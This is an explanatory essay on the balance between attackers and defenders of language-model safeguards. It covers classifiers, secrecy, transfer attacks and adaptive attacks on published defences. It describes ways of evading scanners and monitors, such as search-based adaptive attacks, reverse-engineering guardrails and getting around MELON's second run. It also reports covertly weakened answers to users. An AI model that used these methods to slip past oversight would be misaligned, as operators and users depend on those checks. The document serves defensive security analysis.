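# Do defenders or attackers of language-model systems have the advantage? Private scanners, unknown configurations and the cost of bypassing several safeguards

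## What does each side know and control?

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text and, in newer products, also runs code, browses the web and handles email for its user. Companies that offer these models as a service use several safeguards at once to prevent serious misuse, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also use scanners, which are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and flag what looks dangerous. Scanners are also called guardrails, filters, detectors or monitors in the literature.

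A common rule of thumb in computer security is that attackers have the advantage, because they need to find only one hole the defender missed. Operators of language models have some reasons to think their own position is better. Outsiders cannot inspect their scanners, do not know how the system is set up, and have to get past every safeguard in the same attempt. How strong these reasons are depends on what each side can see and change.

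### A request on its way through the system

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is innocent, but it is about a toxin.

An input scanner first scores how likely the user's question is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the system blocks the question or passes it to a weaker model. Otherwise the question goes to the main model, which may still refuse to answer because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, an output scanner checks the answer, often in small batches as the model produces it, and can cut it off. Afterwards the operator can search its logs for patterns that aren't visible in any single exchange, and act against an account.

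Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026: trained refusals, classifiers on requests and outputs, and later analysis of misuse patterns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists similar safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate input and output monitors are now standard for the most capable models.

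Some scanners examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, rather than the text of the question or answer. A simple classifier called a linear probe can turn a weighted sum of these numbers into a harm score. Probes need very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put this at about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one) for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a small external scanner. According to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), such monitors can in many cases be harder to bypass than text filters because they draw on the model's own processing of the response.

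The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic combines a probe with a larger external scanner. The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the scanner, which reads the reply together with the question because some replies look harmless on their own. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the scanner's.

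*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these scanners, defines a successful attack on such a system as one in which the scanner's verdict is "allow" and the reply serves the harmful goal. An attack therefore fails if the input gets past the scanner but the model refuses, or if the model gives a harmful reply but the output scanner catches it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The attacker is a customer, who can type a request, see the response, and try again with different wording. When a scanner blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, so the attacker learns whether the scanner blocked each attempt.

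In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read for the customer, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the model will follow them against the customer's intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" injection and reserves "direct" for users who try to override the developer's instructions. The attacker may never see the model's reply. If nothing happens, they cannot easily tell whether a scanner caught the instructions, the model ignored them, or nobody opened the page. They learn of a success only when it has an effect they can observe, such as a message arriving.

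Injectors can partly make up for what they can't see by opening their own account, playing the victim and rehearsing the attack there, provided the real victim's system runs the same safeguards. Account-level monitoring also affects the two attackers differently, because a jailbreaker risks losing the account they are working from, while a live injection arrives through an innocent person's account.

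### The operator's advantages

The case for the defender consists of three claims, and they are easy to run together.

1. The attacker cannot rehearse against a private scanner. Without its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or its scores, they have no copy on which to try thousands of variants unobserved. Each trial has to go through the operator's live service, where it leaves a record.
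2. The attacker does not know the configuration: which safeguards are running, in what order, and with what thresholds and instructions. After a failure they may not know which part stopped them, or what to change.
3. The attacker must pass every safeguard with the same input. An input altered enough to fool a scanner may no longer get a useful answer from the model.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Fable 5 scanners private, but part of the configuration is public. In a post on its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic listed in detail the cyber activities those scanners are and are not meant to block, and noted that it also publishes the model's system prompts, which are its standing instructions. A scanner can also be public while its configuration is secret. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input scanner with openly released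 weights. An operator who installs it could keep every threshold secret, but an attacker could still practise on an identical copy of the scanner.

Configuration can also vary from one customer to the next. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so an attack that worked on one account may fail on a higher-risk one. Operators also have records that no outsider has. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's terms for the two models require 30-day retention of all traffic.

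An operator could go further and hide the fact that a safeguard has acted. This deprives an attacker of the yes-or-no signal, but it also leaves an honest user with a bad answer and no way of knowing why. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had tried this. The company disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be about 3,000 exchanges a day on a service handling 10 million. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

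All three claims assume that the attacker has to go through the operator's system. None of them applies if a developer releases the model's weights and the attacker can run the model on their own machines. Scanners are external by definition, as Wang and colleagues stress, and don't change the model's weights, so the attacker can run the model without them. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusal, which the attacker can study with full access and without being monitored.

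### The attacker's advantages

However, an attacker may need only one success, though some successes are much more useful than others. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that were probably harmless anyway, narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A narrow jailbreak can be enough for someone who wants a single dangerous answer, but probably not for someone who needs help throughout a long technical project, so much of the testing focuses on universal jailbreaks.

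Attempts are also cheap, and the attacker can repeat them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) it reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. So cheapness is a fact about some systems and not others, but where it holds, repetition does a lot of work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would reach even odds of at least one success after about 18 tries at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, and 330 is still a small number for a person who can plant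 text on many web pages. (Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a bad idea gains little, and learning from failures gains more than this arithmetic allows.)

Successful attacks can spread, too. One skilled person may spend months on a technique that others then copy in minutes. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates techniques on "discoverability". A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes ease of discovery in its draft scale.

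Finally, the attacker moves after the operator has put a defence in place, and so can study that defence and choose when to attack. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic later judged the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. At the time of that assessment, no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The speed is still notable because, by Anthropic's account, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch.

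### How testers describe an attack

Every test result in this field depends on what the tester allowed the attacker to know and do. An attacker with white-box access sees a system's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its responses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes degrees of black-box access for classifiers in general. The attacker may have many queries or few, and may see a numerical score or only the final verdict. An attacker facing a scanner around a language model usually sees only the verdict, or not even that if the safeguard is silent.

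A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, but it can make a new defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks were written to beat something else. OpenAI's static jailbreak test has this problem. Attacker models generated its prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models do worse on it by construction. OpenAI reduced the problem by drawing half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. OpenAI's version gives attackers several turns to adjust, and for a budget of n attempts it counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Carlini and colleagues, writing about image classifiers and similar systems, considered testing without adaptation to be "of very limited utility", and thought testers should normally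 assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Whether an operator can still rely on secrecy is a separate question.

OpenAI ran both of these jailbreak tests on the model without its production scanners, so the tests measure one safeguard. The result for the whole system could be quite different.

The attack success rate, the usual summary figure, means little unless one knows what it is a share of. Wang and colleagues distinguish the rate at which attacks succeed against the whole system from the rate at which they pass the scanner, since the model may refuse what the scanner lets through. Whether success is measured per attempt or per target question matters even more. Testers of the Cunningham system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious attack, a success rate of roughly 0.0005% per attempt. An attack counted as serious if it answered more than five of eight target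 questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so the success rate of that one attack was above 60% per question.

### Why operators cannot simply block more

An operator could stop more attacks by lowering its scanner's thresholds. The main constraint is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that the scanner wrongly flags. At 10 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.1% means blocking about 10,000 harmless ones. If 100 of that day's exchanges are attacks and the scanner catches 90, fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,090 flagged exchanges is an attack. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for closing an account.

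Published figures fall on both sides of that rate. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 38,000 exchanges out of 10 million. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% for their system, or 5,000. Both figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so somewhat fewer harmless exchanges were blocked. Part of the improvement comes from the two-stage design. The probe can flag exchanges readily because they then go to a better scanner, and the user notices nothing. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that a threshold delivers the intended false-positive rate only if the scanner's scores match how often such inputs are actually attacks.

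Some operators accept many more false positives where the potential harm is extreme. Anthropic sets its scanners to block some requests that it expects to be benign, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so the student's question about captopril would very likely have gone to a weaker model. An update in August cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's own testing, though toxicology remained among the subjects that trigger them. The new scanner that Anthropic added to fix the Amazon bypass blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

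An attacker can exploit this constraint without knowing how the scanner works. Anthropic observes that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The operator's mistakes are most harmful on these requests, because allowing them can help an attacker, while blocking them also blocks vaccine researchers who have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

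## Is it sound to rely on a secret scanner?

The idea that an operator gains by keeping its scanner private conflicts with one of the oldest rules in security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in a French military journal that a cipher system should not require secrecy, and that an army should be able to lose it to the enemy without trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used." Cryptographers now publish their algorithms and hide only the keys, and "security by obscurity" is their dismissive name for protecting a system by hiding how it works.

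Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system's security to depend on a secret key but not on a secret design. Whether it is sound to rely on a secret scanner therefore depends largely on whether the scanner's weights are more like a key or a design.

### What makes a good secret

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) compares a system's design to a lock. A thief who understands the mechanism should still be unable to open the door without the key. On a computer, keys and programs are both strings of bits, so it isn't obvious why one should be easier to hide than the other. Pavlovic argues that programs are harder to hide because a disguised program must still run, whereas encrypted data only has to stay secret. Theorists have proved that some programs cannot stay secret and still run, and in practice reverse engineering works well enough that nobody should count on it failing.

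Carlini and colleagues argue that anyone whose machine-learning defence depends on a secret should justify the assumption that it will stay secret. In general, the defender should be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about it. A 128-bit cryptographic key easily meets this standard, because a computer can generate a new one almost instantly and a wrong guess rules out only one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values. Their example of a secret that fails is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a neural network. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the output they saw.

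### Comparing a scanner with a key

A private scanner's weights stay secret as long as nobody steals them. The operator also avoids the problem of disguised programs, because attackers never get a copy of the scanner.

However, a scanner's verdict on one request is evidence about similar requests, because a scanner that treated similar requests in unrelated ways would be useless. A wrong guess at a cryptographic key, by comparison, reveals almost nothing about the right one. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, though real verdicts carry less information because many of them are predictable. But the attacker only needs to find one harmful input that the scanner misjudges, and they can do that without learning any of its weights.

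Replacing a scanner is also much harder than replacing a key. The operator has to gather examples, train the new version and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, but a new scanner trained on similar data to block the same topics probably shares many of the old one's blind spots. Image classifiers provide some indirect evidence for this, since an attack developed on one network often works on another with a different architecture. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label transfer less well than attacks that accept any wrong label. But this offers little protection to a scanner with two verdicts, because the only wrong verdict on a harmful request is the one the attacker wants.

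A scanner also differs from a cryptographic key in that nobody can say how hard it is to guess. A cryptographer knows the distribution a key came from and can calculate an attacker's chances of guessing it. A scanner may have billions of weights, but attackers know roughly what it is for, and the operator may have published the topics it blocks. The thresholds are easier to change than the weights, but the operator has only a narrow range to choose from without causing too many false positives, so keeping them secret hides little from an attacker.

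A scanner's weights therefore seem less like a key than like a design that the operator has kept on its own servers. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming a well-informed attacker even when access is black-box. They point to a type of defence for image classifiers that disrupts the gradients, the values that show an attacker which changes to an input would have the most effect. The defence stopped attacks that needed gradients but left the weak points in place, and other researchers recovered the missing information through queries or a different calculation.

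### Giving a classifier a real key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to build a classifier that would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the label that the classifier gives to any image, but doesn't know a secret key. In their experiments, the key determined one fixed shuffle of the pixels, applied to every image, and the classifier learned from the shuffled images. Each image had 784 pixels, so the number of possible shuffles has more than 1,900 digits, and an attacker can't realistically find the right one by guessing.

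They tested this with two well-known attacks that use gradients to find small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The results below are the share of 1,000 test images that each classifier got wrong.

| Images and attack | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, no attack | Keyed classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, stronger attack | about 100% | 3% | 9–15% |
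| Handwritten digits, simpler attack | 92% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Clothing, stronger attack | about 100% | 11.5% | 12–13% |
| Clothing, simpler attack | 61% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The key made a large difference but somewhat reduced accuracy. Without any attack, the ordinary classifier in the stronger clothing test got 7.5% of images wrong, while the keyed one got 11.5% wrong. However, Taran and colleagues left attacks that don't use gradients to future work, and those attacks matter most for a private scanner because outsiders can't see its gradients.

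There are other obstacles to using the idea for language models. Each classifier works with only one shuffle, so changing the key means retraining. A scanner built on a language model also relies on what that model learned from ordinary text, and scrambling the words would make much of that knowledge unusable. Most importantly, a key seems likely to help against attacks that exploit accidental details of a network, but much less against a dangerous request that reads like legitimate research. The scanner would misjudge that request because of what it learned to classify as harmless, and it would probably learn the same thing under any key.

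### Random verdicts and silent classifiers

Carlini and colleagues do accept randomness as a secret if the system draws it afresh at each use. An attacker who knows the distribution still doesn't know the next draw. But this kind of secret doesn't always help the defender. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues tested random verdicts on five small datasets, including one of phishing examples. If their classifier was 80% confident that an input was legitimate, it accepted the input with 80% probability.

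This reduced the share of attack inputs that got through by about 23% on average when attackers relied on a single answer to each probe. Attackers who sent every probe five times, and trusted only unanimous answers, recovered most of the loss. This works because an input that the classifier accepts 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five times in a row, while one that it accepts half the time has only a 3% chance. The defence therefore made attackers send five times as many queries, which helps an operator who watches for suspicious accounts. But random verdicts can also help attackers. If a scanner blocks a harmful request 80% of the time, at random, someone who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. A scanner with fixed verdicts that blocked the request once would block it all ten times.

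The same researchers had what seems to me the more promising idea of a classifier that has no say in the verdict.

In one experiment, the working classifier used a random half of the available features (the measured properties of each input), and a second classifier, whose outputs were kept secret, used the other half. Attackers got 99% of their inputs past the working classifier, but the second classifier caught between 33% and 68% of those, depending on the dataset. Leaving out half the features lowered the working classifier's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

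This secret does well by Carlini and colleagues' standard because the silent classifier affects no answer, so probing can't reveal it, at least until the operator visibly acts on what it finds. Sethi and colleagues argue that the approach doesn't directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because attackers may know all the features and be wrong only about which ones matter. The choice of which half to hide is a little like a key, but a small one, because there are only 12,870 ways to choose 8 features out of 16.

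A silent classifier helps the defender notice an attack and retrain afterwards, but it doesn't stop the attack. That may be fine for a spam filter, where the harm builds up over many messages. It is much less satisfactory if the model has already given a user instructions for making a pathogen, or followed an injected instruction to send a customer's files to a stranger.

### The case for hiding the design

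Pavlovic disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. Shannon assumed that attackers have unlimited computing power and unlimited reasoning ability. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman replaced the first assumption with the more realistic one that attackers have limited computing power, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. But cryptographers still assume that someone will find any attack that exists. Pavlovic thinks this is unrealistic too, and proposes measuring how hard an attack is to find by the number of steps it takes to derive it from a description of the system. By this measure, an attack that takes little computation to run could still be extremely hard to find.

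He illustrates this with an imaginary system that nobody can break without producing a proof that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science with a million-dollar prize. Most computer scientists think such a proof exists, so an attack may well exist too. The system could still protect a bank account holding a million dollars, because a thief would have to leave behind a proof worth more than the money.

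This is a good argument that the difficulty of finding attacks provides real security, but it doesn't support secrecy. Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code, so a published scanner could benefit from the same difficulty. His case for hiding the design rests on a toy game in which two players push at each other's borders and do better the more they learn about each other. He calls the resulting picture "very crude" and says only that the conclusion follows if further work confirms the model.

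His everyday examples are more persuasive. A childproof lock usually has no key, and works because toddlers don't understand the mechanism. Film companies put the decryption key on every DVD and relied on most people not knowing where to look. Skilled programmers eventually worked out the system, and the industry responded with new technical features and lawsuits. This kind of obscurity stops the unskilled majority for a while, and then someone has to renew it. A private scanner probably gives its operator similar temporary protection, since most people who would like to misuse a chatbot are not expert attackers. The protection is weaker where experts share what they find.

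Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that an operator that installs the best available safeguards and then declines to describe them may well have made an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, not to using it as one measure among many. This suggests testing how much worse a private scanner would perform if its weights leaked, which an operator can do by giving the weights to a team of testers. If the scanner still stops most attacks, secrecy is a useful extra, but if it stops very few, most of the protection came from secrecy. Testing only against attackers who lack the weights can't distinguish these cases, so hidden safeguards need adaptive tests that give attackers different levels of access.

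### Who finds the flaws first?

The usual objection to obscurity is that hiding a system discourages honest researchers more than it discourages criminals. Security experts have said this for decades, mostly from experience. Park and Park (2026) model it mathematically in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

The simplest version has two hackers and two systems. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. The systems differ only in that the open one is free to examine and the closed one costs an amount *k*. Each hacker picks one system to search, or neither, and the first to find a flaw in a system gets a reward. If both search the same system, the more skilled hacker is more likely to get the reward. Bad hackers receive a larger reward than good ones because a serious flaw can sell for far more than a company will pay for a report.

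A hacker chooses the closed system only if the increase in the chance of being first, multiplied by the reward, exceeds *k*. Suppose *k* is 2, the reward is 10 for a bad hacker and 3 for a good one, and the closed system raises the chance of being first by 40 percentage points because fewer rivals are looking there. That increase is worth 4 to the bad hacker, who chooses the closed system, and 1.2 to the good hacker, who doesn't. Park and Park prove that if the bad hacker's reward is at least 2*k*, whoever finds a flaw in the closed system is more likely to be bad than whoever finds one in the open system. If *k* is more than half the bad hacker's reward, both hackers may leave the closed system alone.

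That result applies only once somebody has found a flaw, and a closed system could still be safer overall if people rarely find any. For example, if someone finds a flaw in the closed system 30% of the time, and 40% of those finders are bad, bad hackers win 12% of the time. If someone finds a flaw in the open system 90% of the time, and 15% of those finders are bad, bad hackers win 13.5% of the time. The open system becomes safer when there are enough hackers that someone almost always finds a flaw in both.

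The paper's main theorem covers this case. It allows for many systems of different value and a random number of hackers, who differ in skill and motivation. Bad hackers tend to be more motivated than good ones, and the gap is widest among the most motivated. With enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be first into any closed system than into any open one, and the reverse is true of good hackers. The number needed can be small. When one hacker in five is bad and the average bad hacker values a find twice as much as the average good one, the paper's cautious estimates range from 6 to 28 hackers, but when the two groups' motives are nearly the same, they range from 15 to 4,303.

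The proof has limits, which the authors acknowledge. It assumes that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result may fail for very large crowds, though the authors expect it to hold for realistic ones. The model also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, which is a serious gap for scanners because a reported jailbreak helps only if the operator can fix the weakness without creating others. It also matters less who finds the first bypass if the scanner has a practically endless supply of them.

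An operator can also keep a scanner's weights private and still be relatively open in Park and Park's sense, since they count an operator as more open if it pays for reports or promises not to sue researchers. It can also give selected testers better access than the public has. In the example above, halving the cost for good hackers alone, from 2 to 1, would make the closed system worthwhile for them. The model doesn't cover this arrangement because it gives every hacker the same cost for a given system. I take the model as a strong argument against scanners that no friendly outsider can examine, and a weaker one against private scanners with well-supported testers.

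AI may be making obscurity less useful. Park and Park note that AI tools have made it faster to find software flaws and have enabled more people to do it. More hackers would bring the world closer to the conditions of their theorem. AI tools would also weaken Pavlovic's premise by loosening the limits on attackers' reasoning.

### What secrecy costs the operator

The most direct drawback of a private scanner is the loss of outside help. Hall and colleagues describe three practices that security researchers have come to rely on: inviting people to look for weaknesses, acting on what they report, and publishing the findings so that others can avoid the same mistakes. A private scanner makes all three harder. An honest tester without special access knows no more than an attacker about what stopped a request, so their report will be vaguer and designers of other scanners will learn less from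 it.

Openness doesn't guarantee this help. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. If nobody examines an open scanner, attackers can still practise on a copy, and its operator gains little from having published it.

Secrecy also makes it hard for customers to know what they are buying. Park and Park quote Schneier, who says that before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers bought the products believing they were secure. If an operator today says that its private scanner blocks 99% of attacks, the figure could come from a static or an adaptive test, and a customer who can't run the test has to take the operator's word for it. The operator has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret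 whether or not secrecy improves security, so its preference for secrecy is not evidence that secrecy works.

Some people depend on a scanner they didn't choose, such as the account holders of a bank that uses a language model to handle correspondence. Hall and colleagues argue that technologies people can't realistically avoid need public ways of earning trust, even when users don't ask for them.

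None of this requires an operator to publish everything. Hall and colleagues say their principles don't call for disclosing every detail. When security researchers find a flaw, they already tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. An operator could similarly let independent testers work with its scanner's weights in confidence and publish their success rates, the access they had and the time they spent. Customers would then have figures from someone other than the seller, without attackers getting a copy of the scanner.

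## How do hidden safeguards fare against attackers who adapt?

An attacker who can't inspect a private scanner can still practise on a similar one they can inspect. They can also send requests to the live system and learn from its responses. The better these methods work, the less an operator gains from secrecy.

### Practising on a similar system

An attack developed on one system can also work on another, which is called transfer. It lets an attacker do most of the trial and error where the operator can't see it. Suppose a public scanner and a private one each miss 5% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 requests on the public scanner finds about 50 that it misses. If the two scanners' mistakes were unrelated, only two or three of those 50 would get past the private scanner, no better than untested requests. If the scanners shared half their mistakes, 25 would get past, and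 the attacker would need about two attempts on the private scanner per success instead of 20.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, doubt that any attacker starts from complete ignorance. Anyone who uses a system knows what it is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data its developers used, so they can gather similar data and train a stand-in model. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, explains that attacks on stand-ins often work on the real target because different models share many of the same mistakes. He concludes that hiding a model gives only limited security.

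Different scanners for language models can share the same weaknesses, partly because developers build many of them on the same few openly released models. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, note that Meta's LlamaGuard started from Llama 2, and that the Aegis scanners started from LlamaGuard. If the underlying model handles a certain phrasing incorrectly, every scanner built on it may do the same. Developers also train scanners on the same public collections of known jailbreaks, which leaves the same gaps. And because operators largely agree on what counts as harmful, a request that one scanner classifies as legitimate research will probably pass the next one too.

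Private training data could reduce this overlap. An operator can train its scanner on attacks from its own traffic or testers to cover weaknesses that remain in every public scanner. The benefit depends on how much that data differs from what an attacker could collect.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts generated with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got past separate scanners about 82% of the time on average. Two of the four scanners were OpenAI's moderation services, whose weights are private. However, the average combines public and private scanners, and it covers only whether prompts got past the scanner, not whether a model behind it gave a harmful answer.

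*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44–81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. The contest tested the models' own resistance, not separate scanners. If scanners behave similarly, an attacker who can practise only on weak public scanners may learn little about a strong private one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) cites the contest as evidence of significant barriers to transferring attacks between open models and the most advanced ones.

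### Learning from the target's responses

An attacker with no good stand-in can still learn from the live system, at a speed that depends on how much each response reveals. Suppose an input gets past a scanner only if ten features are right, and each feature has two options. If the attacker sees a score that rises with each correct choice, they can settle the features one at a time in about ten tries. If they see only whether the input was blocked, nine correct choices get the same result as none, and they need about 500 tries on average. Real scanners are more complicated, but the example shows why a test in which attackers see confidence scores may overstate what outsiders can do.

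Attackers can still succeed when they learn only whether each attempt was flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that used only this feedback to find universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

A system's responses can also reveal part of its configuration. Yang and colleagues showed that outsiders can sometimes identify which openly released guardrail, or derivative of one, a system uses. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, reported training approximate copies of the guardrails in commercial chatbots for less than $85 in fees. An attacker with such a copy can go back to practising in private. But this helps only if the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, which a high overall rate of agreement doesn't establish.

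### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections hold up when attackers adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of moving last, which Papernot had also described.

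For each defence, the team picked the methods they thought most likely to succeed. One method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding attempts that came closer to working. In another, called search, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts so far. The team used a gradient-based attack against a single defence. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

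Three of the 12 defences change the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted material to distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Static attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks, and it failed 96–98% of the time. Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on one of them, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time under search, and the other two defences failed in every case. None of these six defences depends on keeping anything secret. The remaining six are four scanners and two systems that do rely on a secret.

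### The four scanners

Three of the four scanners (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers that anyone can download, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested all four on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar and encounters injected instructions. The table gives their results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the median covers only the scenarios with a successful attack.

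| Scanner | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

A good part of the weakness behind the headline figure of 90% lay in the model the scanner protected, which fell to search every time when it had no scanner. With GPT-5 Mini, a more resistant model, search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a scanner, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. But adaptation doesn't explain the failure of PromptGuard and Model Armor, which barely helped even against the static attack, an old and well-known one.

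PIGuard is the clearest case of a scanner that looked perfect on a static test and then failed against an attacker who adapted. It still did best against that attacker, but an agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if an operator tuned it to a tolerable false-positive rate.

These results are limited evidence about secrecy. The search used each scanner's verdict and confidence score but not its weights, so the three open scanners were no more exposed than Model Armor. The test shows that an attacker who gets scores can succeed without weights, but it didn't measure how Model Armor would have done against someone who saw only its verdicts, as many real outsiders would, or against an injector who saw nothing.

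### What was MELON's secret worth?

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with and without knowledge of how it works, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The defence works best if attackers don't know about the second run.

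The search succeeded in 76% of cases against an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, without any knowledge of the defence, MELON. Through trial and error, it found injections that took effect only in the first run. Once the attacking model had the MELON paper and implementation, it quickly found a general way around the defence, and success rose to 95%.

Secrecy therefore reduced the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points. An attacker who didn't know how MELON worked failed about five times as often as one who did (24% of cases against 5%), which matters to someone who gets only one chance. But search succeeded against the same model 100% of the time with no defence, so MELON provided only 24 points of protection even when its workings were secret. About four-fifths of that protection against this attacker came from secrecy.

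The 19 points can't be applied directly to private scanners. MELON's secret is a trick that can be described in a paragraph, while a scanner's secret is a large set of weights, which may help an attacker more or less than knowing the trick. The comparison also comes from one model, and Nasr and colleagues note that their search results vary a lot from run to run.

Data Sentinel, the other defence that relies on a secret, uses something closer to a cryptographic key. It gives a detector model the incoming material, along with an instruction to ignore that material and repeat a secret string. If the detector fails to repeat the string, the material has probably diverted it, so the system flags the input. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks.

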